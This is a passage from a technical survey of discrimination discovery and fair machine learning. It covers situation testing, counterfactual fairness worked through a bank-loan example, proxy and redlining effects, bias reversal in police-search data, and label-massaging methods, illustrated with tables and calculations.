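| Tenured | 100 of 1,194 (8.4%) | 31 of 792 (3.9%) | 0.47 | 1.05 |

In the tenured programme, women were less than half as likely as men to pass, a ratio far below the four-fifths threshold. The risk ratio, which compares rejection rates, is still close to 1 because reviewers rejected nearly everyone.

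Experience might have explained some of the gap. In the tenured programme, 48% of the men but only 37% of the women had more than 20 publications. Romei and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to estimate the effect of gender with publications, age, costs, research area and other features held constant. Women's odds of passing were 0.72 times men's in the untenured programme, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 0.42 times men's in the tenured programme, where the difference was significant at the 99% level. They left out the interviews because few proposals got that far and the file did not record how applicants had performed in them.

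They then compared each rejected woman's proposal with its eight nearest neighbours from women and its eight nearest from men. They noted that some laws and courts had treated a difference of 5 percentage points as prima facie evidence, and chose 10 points to be stricter. But with eight neighbours on each side, the smallest possible difference is one person, or 12.5 points, so one more successful man than woman was enough to meet either threshold.

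Checking whether a rejected woman has more successful men than successful women among her neighbours is a very weak test when so few proposals pass. If success had been decided by lottery, about 21% of the rejected women in the untenured programme would still have met this criterion, compared with the 26% that the method labelled as discriminated against. In the tenured programme, the figures were about 28% and 38%. Some of the labels may well be correct, but the method provides no way to identify which.

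Romei and colleagues next trained simple classifiers to describe the labelled proposals, and chose four rules to examine more closely. The last column below gives the probability that so few women would pass if the successes in that context had been distributed at random. The calculation ignores all other features.

| Context | Men who passed | Women who passed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
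| Life sciences, at least two young researchers to hire, few publications with many co-authors | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 5% |
| Physical and analytical chemistry, large budget, aged 35 or under | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 | 19% |
| High spending on both young and established researchers | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 | 7% |
| Tenured, aged 32 or under, requesting at least €310,000 | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 | 0.5% |

In separate regressions for the four contexts, they found a significant disadvantage for women in all except the third. In the third, they also found a possible justification, which was that women's proposals tended to allocate a larger share of their budgets to established researchers, although the fund was meant for young ones. They reported that the result for the chemistry rule was significant at the 95% level, which is hard to believe because only two people in that context passed and the standard error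 was as large as the estimate.

The fourth rule is based on the most data, but its estimate of women's odds, 0.30 times men's, is still too uncertain to distinguish from the 0.42 for the whole programme. All four rules also look stronger than they are, because Romei and colleagues tested them on the same proposals they had searched to find them. Testing them on another year's applications would have avoided this. The study's best evidence is the result for the tenured programme as a whole, which did not depend on a search.

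That result could still be due to something missing from the data, since the regression included the number of each applicant's publications but not how good they were. Such choices matter a great deal in research on grants. A 1997 study of Swedish medical fellowships found that women had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score, whereas a study of 2004 applications to the same funder found a small bias in women's favour. Van den Besselaar, Cruz and Sanz (2024) conclude in *Gender bias in grant allocation* that findings of bias depend on a study's design and on which other factors it takes into account.

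Adding features does not always improve the comparison, because some may themselves result from discrimination. If women have fewer publications because universities gave them less time for research, comparing them with men who have equally few will hide part of the disadvantage. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, a short summary of the method, Ruggieri and Turini acknowledged that earlier discovery work had relied on simple correlations and that the field had begun to recognise the importance of causal analysis.

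### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each feature. Each equation gives the feature's value as a function of its direct causes and a term U, which stands for everything else about the person that affects that feature. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to the feature it affects.

Alvarez and Ruggieri use an invented bank as an example. In their model, being a woman lowers a person's salary and savings by amounts that vary from person to person. With the average amounts, and A = 1 for women and 0 for men, the equations are:

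salary = U1 − 15,000 × A

balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,200 × A + U2

The bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × balance is more than 225,000. It does not use sex.

Take a woman with a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 25,000. Her score is 90,000 + 125,000 = 215,000, so the bank refuses her. The twin test would find nothing wrong, since a man with the same salary and balance would also get 215,000. The causal model can be used to work out what her salary and balance would have been if she had been a man, in three steps:

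1. Abduction: find her U terms from the known figures. U1 = 90,000 + 15,000 = 105,000, and U2 = 25,000 + 1,200 − 27,000 = −800.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U terms. Her salary becomes 105,000 and her balance 31,500 − 800 = 30,700.

The counterfactual score is 105,000 + 153,500 = 258,500, so as a man she would have got the loan.

Matt Kusner and colleagues built a definition of fairness on this idea in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for each person has the same probability in the actual world as in the counterfactual one:

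P(Ŷ with A set to a | X, A) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X, A).

Ŷ is the prediction, X is the person's other features, and a and a′ are the actual and alternative values of the protected attribute. The bank's rule fails for this woman, but it would treat a much poorer woman the same under either value, because an extra 43,500 points would still leave her below 225,000.

The definition counts every effect of sex on the decision, whatever its route. Courts may accept some routes and not others. A bank could argue that it is entitled to consider salary, even if women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere. Path-specific effects, which Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu applied to discrimination in 2017, measure the influence that travels along chosen arrows only. The 43,500 points in the example divide as follows:

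- 15,000 come directly through salary.
- 22,500 come through the effect of salary on the balance (5 × 0.3 × 15,000).
- 6,000 come from the lower balances of women with the same salary (5 × 1,200).

If a court accepts the effects of salary, only the last 6,000 points count against the bank. Adding them gives the woman 221,000 points, which is still too few for the loan. The same equations show discrimination under one definition and none under the other, and choosing between the definitions requires a legal and moral judgement about salaries. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) use a related division into direct and indirect effects to express each type of discrimination as a proportion.

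### Counterfactual situation testing

Kusner's definition compares one real person with one imaginary person. Alvarez and Ruggieri combined it with the neighbour method, partly because courts want evidence of a pattern. Their test compares the k women most like the complainant with the k men most like her counterfactual self. In the example, these would be women who earn about 90,000 and men who earn about 105,000.

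The two groups are deliberately different. If women generally earn less than they would as men, a man earning 90,000 is not really in the same position as a woman earning 90,000, because he didn't face the same obstacles. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they attribute to the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann.

They compared the new test with the older one on two datasets. They used 15 neighbours on each side and counted any excess in the women's refusal rate as a case. Figures in brackets count the cases they found statistically significant.

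| Data | People tested | Older test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic loans, by sex | 1,712 women | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, by race | about 3,500 non-white applicants | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, by sex | about 9,500 women | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |

The new test found about five times as many cases in the loan data and nearly eight times as many cases of race discrimination in the law school data. For sex discrimination, the two tests found almost the same number of cases, and fewer of the new test's cases were significant.

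These increases do not show that the new test is more accurate. Alvarez and Ruggieri generated the loan data with equations that gave women lower salaries and balances, then gave the test the same equations. In the extra cases the test found in this data, the bank had refused 92% of the similar women and 99% of the similar men, but only 5% of the better-off men in the counterfactual comparison. Whether these women suffered discrimination depends on whether the better-off men are the right comparison. The law school data described real applicants, but Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated the admission decisions by applying their own cut-off to grades and test scores, which admitted 2.3% of applicants.

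They also ran a version of the test that includes the complainant and her counterfactual in the two groups. In the loan data it found 420 cases, including all 376 women whom the bank refused but would have accepted as men. The other 44 were fair by Kusner's definition. On average, these women's salaries and balances were just high enough for a loan, so many of them had probably not been refused. The test flagged them because the bank had refused some similar women. Such cases may be useful to a regulator looking for patterns, but they would be an odd basis for an individual complaint.

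The confidence intervals also need care. For one complainant, the bank had refused all 16 people in the first group and none of the 16 in the second, and the reported interval for the difference in refusal rates ran from 1.00 to 1.00. A sample of 32 people can't justify complete certainty, but the standard formula gives an interval of zero width whenever everyone within each group gets the same decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples as an alternative. They also correct for testing two protected attributes, but not for testing thousands of people.

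Alvarez and Ruggieri's most novel result concerns people who belong to two protected groups. According to them, EU law recognises "multiple" discrimination, where someone suffers separately as a woman and as a non-white person, but not "intersectional" discrimination against non-white women as such. Among the non-white women in the law school data, they found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. In the cases that only the intersectional test found, the disparity was mainly by race. Testing by race alone gave average refusal rates of 93% for the complainants' group and 23% for the comparison group, while testing by sex alone gave 96% and 94%. These women could have complained of race discrimination, but a rule that required proof on both grounds would have rejected their claims. In the Italian grant data, women from the south, a historically disadvantaged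 region, fared no worse by this measure than women in general.

### Disputes over the causal model

Datasets don't come with causal graphs, so the analyst has to assume one, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth to check it against. Their simplified method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the features at once, which is very hard to test. They argue that the graph should be treated as evidence on which the parties and outside experts agree, and that it at least makes the parties' assumptions explicit. This would work better in a policy discussion than in a lawsuit, because a bank accused of discrimination has an incentive to propose a graph in which sex does not affect salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri leave the case of several competing graphs to future work.

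A more basic objection is that race and sex may not be causes of the required kind. Critics including Kohler-Hausmann, Lily Hu, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart regard these categories as social constructs. Being black in the United States is bound up with where people live, how others treat them and what their families were able to own. On this view, it makes no sense to change someone's race and leave the rest of their life as it was, which is what the twin test and the older form of situation testing try to do.

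Alvarez and Ruggieri largely agree, and argue that a structural model avoids the mistake of holding everything else fixed, because it changes the other features as well. That answers the complaint, but it doesn't fully answer the suggestion that disadvantages in housing or income are part of what race is, rather than separate effects of it. If they are, a causal arrow from race to income misdescribes the relationship, even if the numbers attached to it are accurate.

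Experiments can avoid part of this problem by changing only what a decision maker sees, such as the name on a job application, so nobody has to imagine an applicant with a different life. Similar tests are easy to run on a model and need no causal graph. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, a tool that keeps a person's other features fixed, varies the protected attributes and counts how many clearly different outputs a neural network gives. A solver first looks for a pair of inputs that the network treats differently, or proves that none exists. A randomised search then looks for the worst cases.

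One network trained on Adult, a file of US census records used for predicting income, had 90 possible combinations of protected attributes. For some inputs that were identical apart from those attributes, the network gave as many as 19 distinct outputs. HyFair found an average of 18.6 pairs that the network treated differently, while Fairify, an earlier tool, found 0.6. These differences are good evidence that the network relied directly on protected attributes, and finding them doesn't require a sample of past decisions. But a network that never receives those attributes would pass automatically, even if it had learned to redline.

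Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define unfairness as the probability that the recorded decision differs from the one the person deserved. Nobody can observe the deserved decision, so they estimate it using strong assumptions. They assume that people with the same relevant features deserve the same decision regardless of group, and that employers may turn down deserving women or hire undeserving men, but never the reverse. They also assume that some feature, such as a qualification, affects what people deserve but not how often employers treat them unfairly.

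An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose an employer hires 60% of women with the qualification and 30% of those without, along with 82% and 46% of men. Suppose also that it turns down the same share of deserving women whether or not they have the qualification. Qualified people must then be twice as likely to deserve a job (0.60 / 0.30). The men's rejection rates of 18% and 54% similarly imply that qualified people are a third as likely not to deserve one. Both conditions hold only if 80% of qualified people and 40% of the others deserve a job. The employer hired 60% of the qualified women when 80% deserved a job, so it turned away a quarter of the deserving women. The calculation would give the wrong answer if employers were more willing to overlook a deserving woman when she lacked the qualification.

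This method also leads to a different conclusion about the woman with a salary of 90,000. If salary and balance determine who deserves a loan, and the bank's cut-off is right, then she and a man with the same figures both deserved to be refused. Counterfactual situation testing would instead compare her with men earning 105,000, on the grounds that she would have earned that much if she had been a man.

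## How a model inherits bias when the protected attribute is removed

The invented bank that refused a woman earning 90,000 did not use sex in its lending rule. Leaving out the protected attribute is the obvious precaution against a discriminatory model, but it may hardly change the model's predictions. It may still be enough for some legal purposes. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), most scholars of US law have assumed that a model without protected attributes avoids disparate treatment, unless its designers deliberately chose other features to disadvantage a group.

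### The redlining effect in four datasets

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested the effect of removing the protected attribute from decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree and then whether they work full time. For each of four datasets, they trained one tree with the attribute and one without it, and measured the discrimination score of each tree's predictions. They called the discrimination that remains without the attribute the redlining effect.

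| Dataset | What the tree predicts | Score with the attribute | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | income above $50,000 | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| German credit | good or bad credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Communities and Crimes | high or low violent crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | high-level or low-level occupation | 34.91% | 17.92% |

Deleting the sex column made no real difference to the score in Census Income, the US file also known as Adult, but cut it roughly in half in the Dutch census. The remaining columns probably explain the contrast. Census Income has a column for family relationships, with values that include "husband" and "wife", which still identified the sex of many married people. The Dutch columns include marital status, household size and position in the household, but none identifies sex so plainly, so the tree could only partly recover the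 deleted information.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. The German file has only 1,000 records, so a change of 1.8 points may be noise, and Kamiran and Calders left the file out of their later experiments because it was small. Each record in Communities and Crimes describes one of 1,994 American communities, not a person. Kamiran and Calders created the protected attribute by splitting a column on the share of black residents into high and low. If that column stayed among the features, deleting the new attribute removed no information.

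The Census Income labels record what people earned, and the gap between men and women in the data itself was 19.45 points. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders point out in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of a gap like this.

### A neighbourhood as a proxy

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 past applicants, 500 from a favoured group and 500 from a disadvantaged group. The groups are equally creditworthy, but the loan officers approved 70% of the favoured group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. Within each group, they ignored where applicants lived. The neighbourhoods are segregated, with 80% of the disadvantaged group and 20% of the favoured group living in the North.

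| | Favoured group approved | Disadvantaged group approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| South | 280 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Total | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

Now the bank deletes the group column and trains a model to predict its officers' decisions from the neighbourhood alone. The most accurate score the model can give is 0.46 for anyone in the North and 0.64 for anyone in the South. The average score is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.604 for the favoured group, and 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.496 for the disadvantaged group. The model has inherited 10.8 points of the original 30-point gap, although the neighbourhood did not influence the officers and has nothing to do with creditworthiness.

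The amount inherited depends on how well the features reveal the group. Let q be the probability that an applicant belongs to the favoured group, given the features in the model. Here q is 0.2 in the North and 0.8 in the South. Because past decisions depended only on the group, the score for any applicant is a weighted average of the two approval rates:

score = 0.4 + (0.7 − 0.4) × q.

The gap in average scores is therefore 0.3 times the gap in average q. The average q is 0.68 for the favoured group and 0.32 for the disadvantaged group, so the gap in average scores is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108.

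The factor of 0.36 can be calculated for any set of features. Let A be 1 for members of the favoured group and 0 for everyone else. For any quantity, the difference between the two groups' averages equals its covariance with A divided by the variance of A. Since q is the average of A among people with the same features, its covariance with A is simply the variance of q. This gives the general rule:

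inherited gap = original gap × Var(q) / Var(A).

The fraction is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. It is 0 if they are unrelated to the group and 1 if they reveal it completely. In the example, every applicant's q is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, so Var(q) is 0.09. Var(A) is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

A model can inherit more bias from several weak proxies than from one. Suppose the bank also records which of two supermarkets each applicant uses, and the split is again 80% to 20%, with supermarket and neighbourhood unrelated within each group. The two features together explain 53% of the variance in group membership, and the inherited gap rises to 15.9 points. A model trained on dozens of such features could inherit nearly the whole gap, even if no single feature looked suspicious.

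A bank also has to turn scores into decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model that uses only the neighbourhood approves everyone in the South and nobody in the North, where the loan officers approved 46% of applicants. It therefore approves 80% of the favoured group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. This gap of 60 points is twice the gap in the officers' decisions.

Deleting the group column still narrowed the gap in approval rates. With the column, the favoured group would score 0.7 and the other group 0.4, so the same cut-off would approve all of the first and none of the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. The deletion also lowered accuracy from 65% to 59%, if accuracy means agreement with the officers.

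The discrimination score is very sensitive to the cut-off. At 0.45, the bank would approve everyone and the score would be zero. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives a similar example of a program that ranks every job candidate of one nationality above every equally qualified candidate of another. If the employer has room to interview them all, an auditor who sees only the decisions would find no discrimination, but the same ranking could exclude the lower-ranked group in the next round.

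### When the proxy is also a qualification

In the example, the neighbourhood was unrelated to creditworthiness, so the bank could delete it without losing useful information. Many features are harder to remove. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an influential article on US employment law, pointed out that criteria relevant to a decision may also be reliable proxies for a protected group. Calders and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*, use the example of a postcode that reveals both an applicant's ethnicity and the value of the property. If the bank deleted the postcode, it would lose information it needs to value the property.

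Kamiran and Calders removed sex from the Census Income dataset, then the feature most correlated with sex, then the next, and so on. Discrimination usually fell, but so did accuracy. They generally got a better trade-off between discrimination and accuracy by changing the training data in other ways instead of deleting columns.

Keeping a relevant feature while deleting the protected attribute causes a different problem. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, explain it with a standard result from statistics called omitted-variable bias. Suppose that salaries follow the equation

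y = b0 + b1x + βs + e,

where x is education, s is membership of an ethnic minority, β is the effect of that membership on pay, and e is random noise. An analyst who leaves out s and fits a straight line to education alone will not get b1 as the value of a year of education. On average, the estimate will be

b1 + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

The second term is the part of the ethnic pay gap that the line now attributes to education. It is zero only if ethnicity does not affect pay or is uncorrelated with education.

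Take an employer who pays 10,000 plus 2,000 for each year of education, but takes off 5,000 if the worker belongs to the minority. Half the workers do. They average 12 years of education and the others 14, with a variance of 4 within each group. Then Var(x) is 5 and Cov(x, s) is −0.5, so the estimated value of a year of education is

2,000 + (−5,000) × (−0.5) / 5 = 2,500.

The model has overvalued education by a quarter because the group that the employer underpaid has less of it. (Žliobaitė and Custers' formula for the constant omits β times the average of s. With that term restored, the fitted line in this example is 1,000 + 2,500 × years.)

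The line predicts average salaries of 31,000 for the minority and 36,000 for the others. Of this 5,000 gap, 4,000 reflects the difference in education at its true value. The other 1,000 is a fifth of the employer's ethnic penalty. Education also explains a fifth of the variance in group membership, so the rule from the neighbourhood example holds here too.

The model also disadvantages some people outside the minority. A majority worker with 12 years of education earned 34,000, and a minority worker with the same education earned 29,000. The model predicts 31,000 for both. It would pass the twin test because the two predictions are equal, but it still penalises the minority as a group by giving education too much weight.

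Žliobaitė and Custers propose including ethnicity when training the model and leaving it out when making decisions. The analyst would then estimate that a year of education adds 2,000 to salary, and could pay everyone 7,500 + 2,000 × years, which leaves the average salary unchanged. The gap between the groups would be 4,000, all of it due to education. Whether that is fair depends on why the minority has less education, which the regression cannot show.

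This advice conflicts with the usual privacy instinct to avoid collecting sensitive data. Žliobaitė reported that lawyers still favoured strict removal of protected attributes, despite evidence that it did not solve the problem. Philosophers have since criticised removal too. Hinsch argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) that any dataset with most of the relevant information will almost inevitably contain proxies for every protected attribute. Hinsch adds that removal can hurt the group it is meant to protect. For example, women cause fewer road accidents on average than men but pay the same premiums where insurers may not consider sex.

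Training a separate model for each group does not remove bias if the labels are biased. Calders and Žliobaitė illustrate this with a university that used to accept men who scored over 70 on a test but accepted women only if they scored at least 80. Neither model would use gender as a feature, but each would learn the old pass mark for its own group, so a man who scored 75 would be accepted and a woman with the same score would be rejected.

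### Where the bias comes from

Proxies carry bias into a model but do not create it. In the examples so far, the bias came from unfair treatment by loan officers, an employer and a university. Calders and Žliobaitė distinguish three ways training data can cause discrimination, even if the analyst wants only accurate predictions. The labels may be wrong, the sample may be unrepresentative, or important features may be missing.

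Label bias mainly affects labels that record decisions, which Calders and Žliobaitė call subjective, while they call labels that record behaviour, such as repayment, objective. Subjective labels can be biased even when the people who assign them are not prejudiced. Kamiran and Calders imagine a survey of hospital patients in which the interviewer covering Eindhoven is quicker than the others to record anxiety. A model would then learn that people in Eindhoven are unusually anxious. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), an early paper on the problem, treats biased decisions and differences in labelling between data sources as the same technical problem, since in both cases a classifier reproduces the unwanted pattern in its predictions.

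Labels can also go out of date. Calders and Žliobaitė quote United States figures showing that women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979 and 81 cents in 2009. A bank that used old records to guess which customers were wealthy would overlook women too often. In that case, removing the link between sex and income would make the model more accurate as well as less discriminatory.

A biased sample can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Calders and Žliobaitė describe a police campaign against drink-driving that concentrates on young people, while officers stop drivers over 40 only if they have strong grounds for suspicion. If 50 of the 1,000 young drivers tested are drunk, and 10 of the 20 women over 40 are, a model trained on these tests would rate the women as ten times as likely to be drunk, because the police tested few women who seemed sober.

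Missing features lead to statistical discrimination. A car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive may rely on sex and age instead, so a calm male driver may pay more than an aggressive female driver with the same car. In a mortgage example from Kamiran and Calders, the missing feature is whether a borrower's family could help with repayments after a job loss. If such family support is related to ethnicity and the bank deletes the ethnicity column, a model trained to predict default will give more weight to proxies for ethnicity.

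Even a complete and representative dataset doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for every group. Žliobaitė notes that learning algorithms usually maximise overall accuracy, regardless of which groups the errors fall on. A classifier with 95% accuracy could be wrong about half the members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and right about everyone else.

### Choosing the wrong target

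A model may accurately predict something the organisation should not be using. The best-known case is an American program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It affected millions of patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. It estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

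The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients the program classed as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The program's designers had used future healthcare costs as a measure of need, since sick people cost more to treat. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, because Black patients had poorer access to care. This offset much of the added cost of Black patients' worse health, so the difference in costs greatly understated the difference in health.

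Hiding race from the program could not have solved this. If two patients are equally ill but one will receive less treatment, a program that predicts cost accurately must rank that patient lower. Better data or a more powerful algorithm would only have made the program better at finding expensive patients. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it only because they had separate data on the patients' health.

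The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic illnesses. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Few problems in this field have had such a simple remedy, though it depended on a better measure of need being available.

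### Machine learning and mortgages

The amount of bias a model inherits depends on how well its features reveal the group, so more powerful algorithms might make the problem worse. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examined this by predicting default on US mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Switching to machine learning lowered the predicted risk for some borrowers, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit.

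A more flexible algorithm might raise the predicted risk of Black borrowers for two reasons. It might combine permitted features to work out a borrower's race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. It might also find real patterns in default that a simpler model misses. Suppose that a low income and a short credit history each add a little risk, but together add a great deal. A simple model that adds the two effects will underestimate the risk of borrowers with both. A flexible one will correct the mistake, and if Black borrowers are more likely to have both, their average predicted risk will rise even though the algorithm hasn't worked out anyone's race.

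To see how this would affect loans, Fuster and colleagues put the predictions into a simple model of a credit market. Machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between groups, which they attributed mainly to its greater flexibility, not to triangulation. However, according to their summary for VoxEU, it helped disadvantaged groups get approved for mortgages. The results show that a larger gap under a more powerful algorithm is not sufficient evidence of redlining, and that a bank could approve more minority borrowers while charging them relatively more. Because the lenders were simulated, the results do not show what any bank did.

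### When prejudice in the data favours its victims

Legal scholars, including Barocas and Selbst, have warned that automated decisions can magnify the discrimination in historical data, a concern often summarised as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that under certain conditions a model instead becomes more favourable to a group as the people who produced its training data become more prejudiced against that group. They call this bias reversal.

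Their main example is police searches for contraband. Let Y be 1 if a pedestrian is carrying contraband and R be 1 if the pedestrian is black. X stands for the details that the police record, such as age and location, and U for what an officer notices but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. The officer makes a search if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left side is the chance of finding contraband, judged from everything the officer can see. The cost of a search is c, and τ measures prejudice. An unprejudiced officer has a τ of zero and applies the same threshold to everyone. As τ rises, the officer searches black pedestrians on weaker grounds.

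The model learns only from pedestrians who were searched, because nobody knows what the others were carrying. Suppose equal numbers of black and white pedestrians have identical recorded details. In each group, half behave in a way that implies a 30% chance of carrying contraband and half in a way that implies a 10% chance, so the true average is 20% for both groups.

An unprejudiced officer with a threshold of 20% searches only the first half of each group and finds contraband in 30% of searches. A prejudiced officer who lowers the threshold to 5% for black pedestrians searches all of them and finds contraband in only 20% of those searches. A model trained on the prejudiced officer's searches will therefore predict a risk of 20% for black pedestrians and 30% for white ones. If the police use the model to decide whom to search, with a cut-off of 25%, they will search all the white pedestrians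 with these details and none of the black ones.

In the proof, a lower threshold admits people whose unrecorded behaviour looked less suspicious than that of anyone already searched, which can only lower the average risk in the group's training data or leave it unchanged. The white group's threshold does not depend on τ, so its predictions stay the same. The same effect occurred in the police campaign against drink-driving, where women over 40 looked dangerous because officers rarely stopped them without good reason.

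The result also applies where prejudice reduces the number of labels, as in lending, where only applicants who receive loans have a repayment record. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, a third have an 80% chance of repaying, a third 90% and a third 98%, and that loan officers can tell them apart at interview. If the officers require at least an 85% chance, they lend to the 90% and 98% groups, and 94% of these borrowers repay. If they require 95% from minority applicants, they lend only to the strongest third, of whom 98% repay. A model trained on repayment will then rate minority applicants as safer than others with the same file. If the officers instead lowered the requirement for minority applicants to 75%, as a form of affirmative action, they would lend to all three groups. The minority repayment rate would then fall to 89%, and the model would rate minority applicants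 as riskier.

Everything depends on what the model predicts and whom the training data includes. The figures below are for black pedestrians in the search example.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Prediction if officers are unprejudiced | Prediction if officers are prejudiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | people searched | 30% | 20% |
| A search | everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting people not searched as having none | everyone | 15% | 20% |

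Only the first model reverses the bias. The second copies the officers' decisions, as the neighbourhood model copied the loan officers', and so inherits their prejudice. The third inherits it because it counts everyone who was not searched as innocent. A lender would make an equivalent mistake by recording every refused applicant as a defaulter. Rambachan and Roth proved that the predictions of the second and third models never fall as τ rises.

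They tested the theory on records of New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model so that these could serve as U. Then they simulated different levels of prejudice by treating some searches as if they had not happened. As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer black pedestrians appeared in the half that the first model rated as riskier, while more appeared in the riskier half under the other two models.

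This confirms that the effect can occur in finite data with realistic features, but the prejudice in the experiment followed the rule that the theory assumes, and real prejudice may not. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions could change if decision makers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. In the lending example, if officers cannot tell which minority applicants are strong and approve a few at random, those borrowers will repay at the group's average of 89%, compared with 94% for the majority, and the model will rate the minority as riskier.

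The theorem also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. Calders and Žliobaitė treat the discovery of a concealed weapon as an objective label, but Rambachan and Roth point out that officers could plant evidence on black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones. The proof also concerns averages in an unlimited population, whereas a lender that approves very few minority applicants leaves little data for estimates. Finally, the theorem compares more and less prejudiced sources of data. It does not imply that the resulting model is fair, and the white pedestrians in the example would have reason to call it unfair.

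So far these models have included race. If the police remove it but the other features reveal it completely, nothing changes, and the proxies carry the reversed bias as they would ordinary bias. If the features reveal race only partly, the benefit may go to the wrong people. For example, nearly all white pedestrians might be in one district and nearly all black pedestrians in another. If prejudiced officers make their extra searches of black people in the mostly white district, the low success rate of those searches will reduce the predicted risk there, and most of the people who benefit will be white. Most will be black if the officers make those searches in the mostly black district instead. Rambachan and Roth conclude that allowing a model to use race may sometimes reduce racial discrimination.

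## 2009–2013: repairing the training data and the learner

Deleting the protected attribute leaves the proxies in place, so a classifier trained on biased records can still discriminate. From 2009, researchers tried keeping the attribute and using it to correct the bias. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, grouped these methods by stage. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing the learning algorithm, and post-processing the trained model or its outputs.

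### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders defined the task as learning a classifier with high accuracy and a low discrimination score, and added two conditions. The classifier should not use the protected attribute to make predictions, because favouring someone for being a woman could expose an organisation to legal claims. It should also accept about the same share of people as the training data does, because a bank or university can offer only a limited number of loans or places.

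They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, even where these might reflect prejudice, and conceded that this was debatable. They argued that any other standard would need assumptions about which labels were wrong, and would then favour methods built on the same assumptions.

Their running example has ten job applicants. The last column gives a simple classifier's estimate of each applicant's chance of being hired.

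| Applicant | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Decision | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | native | high school | board | hired | 98% |
| 2 | man | native | university | board | hired | 89% |
| 3 | man | native | high school | board | hired | 98% |
| 4 | man | non-native | high school | healthcare | hired | 69% |
| 5 | man | non-native | university | healthcare | rejected | 30% |
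| 6 | woman | non-native | university | education | rejected | 2% |
| 7 | woman | native | high school | education | rejected | 40% |
| 8 | woman | native | none | healthcare | hired | 76% |
| 9 | woman | non-native | university | education | rejected | 2% |
| 10 | woman | native | high school | board | hired | 93% |

Four of the five men got a job and two of the five women did, so the discrimination score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

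### Massaging, reweighing and sampling

Massaging changes some of the labels before training. It turns a number of rejected women into hired ones and the same number of hired men into rejected ones, which keeps the total number of jobs the same. The number of pairs needed is

M = score × women × men / everyone = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

The method picks the rejected woman and the hired man closest to the borderline. These are applicant 7, with an estimated 40% chance of being hired, and applicant 4, with 69%. Swapping their labels leaves three of the five men and three of the five women labelled "hired".

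Changing borderline cases should reduce accuracy the least, which is one reason to choose them. Žliobaitė and colleagues add another, based on a simple model of prejudice. Suppose an employer scores each candidate fairly, then adds a few points for men and subtracts the same number for women. Candidates far above or below the pass mark get the same result either way, so any wrong labels belong to people near it.

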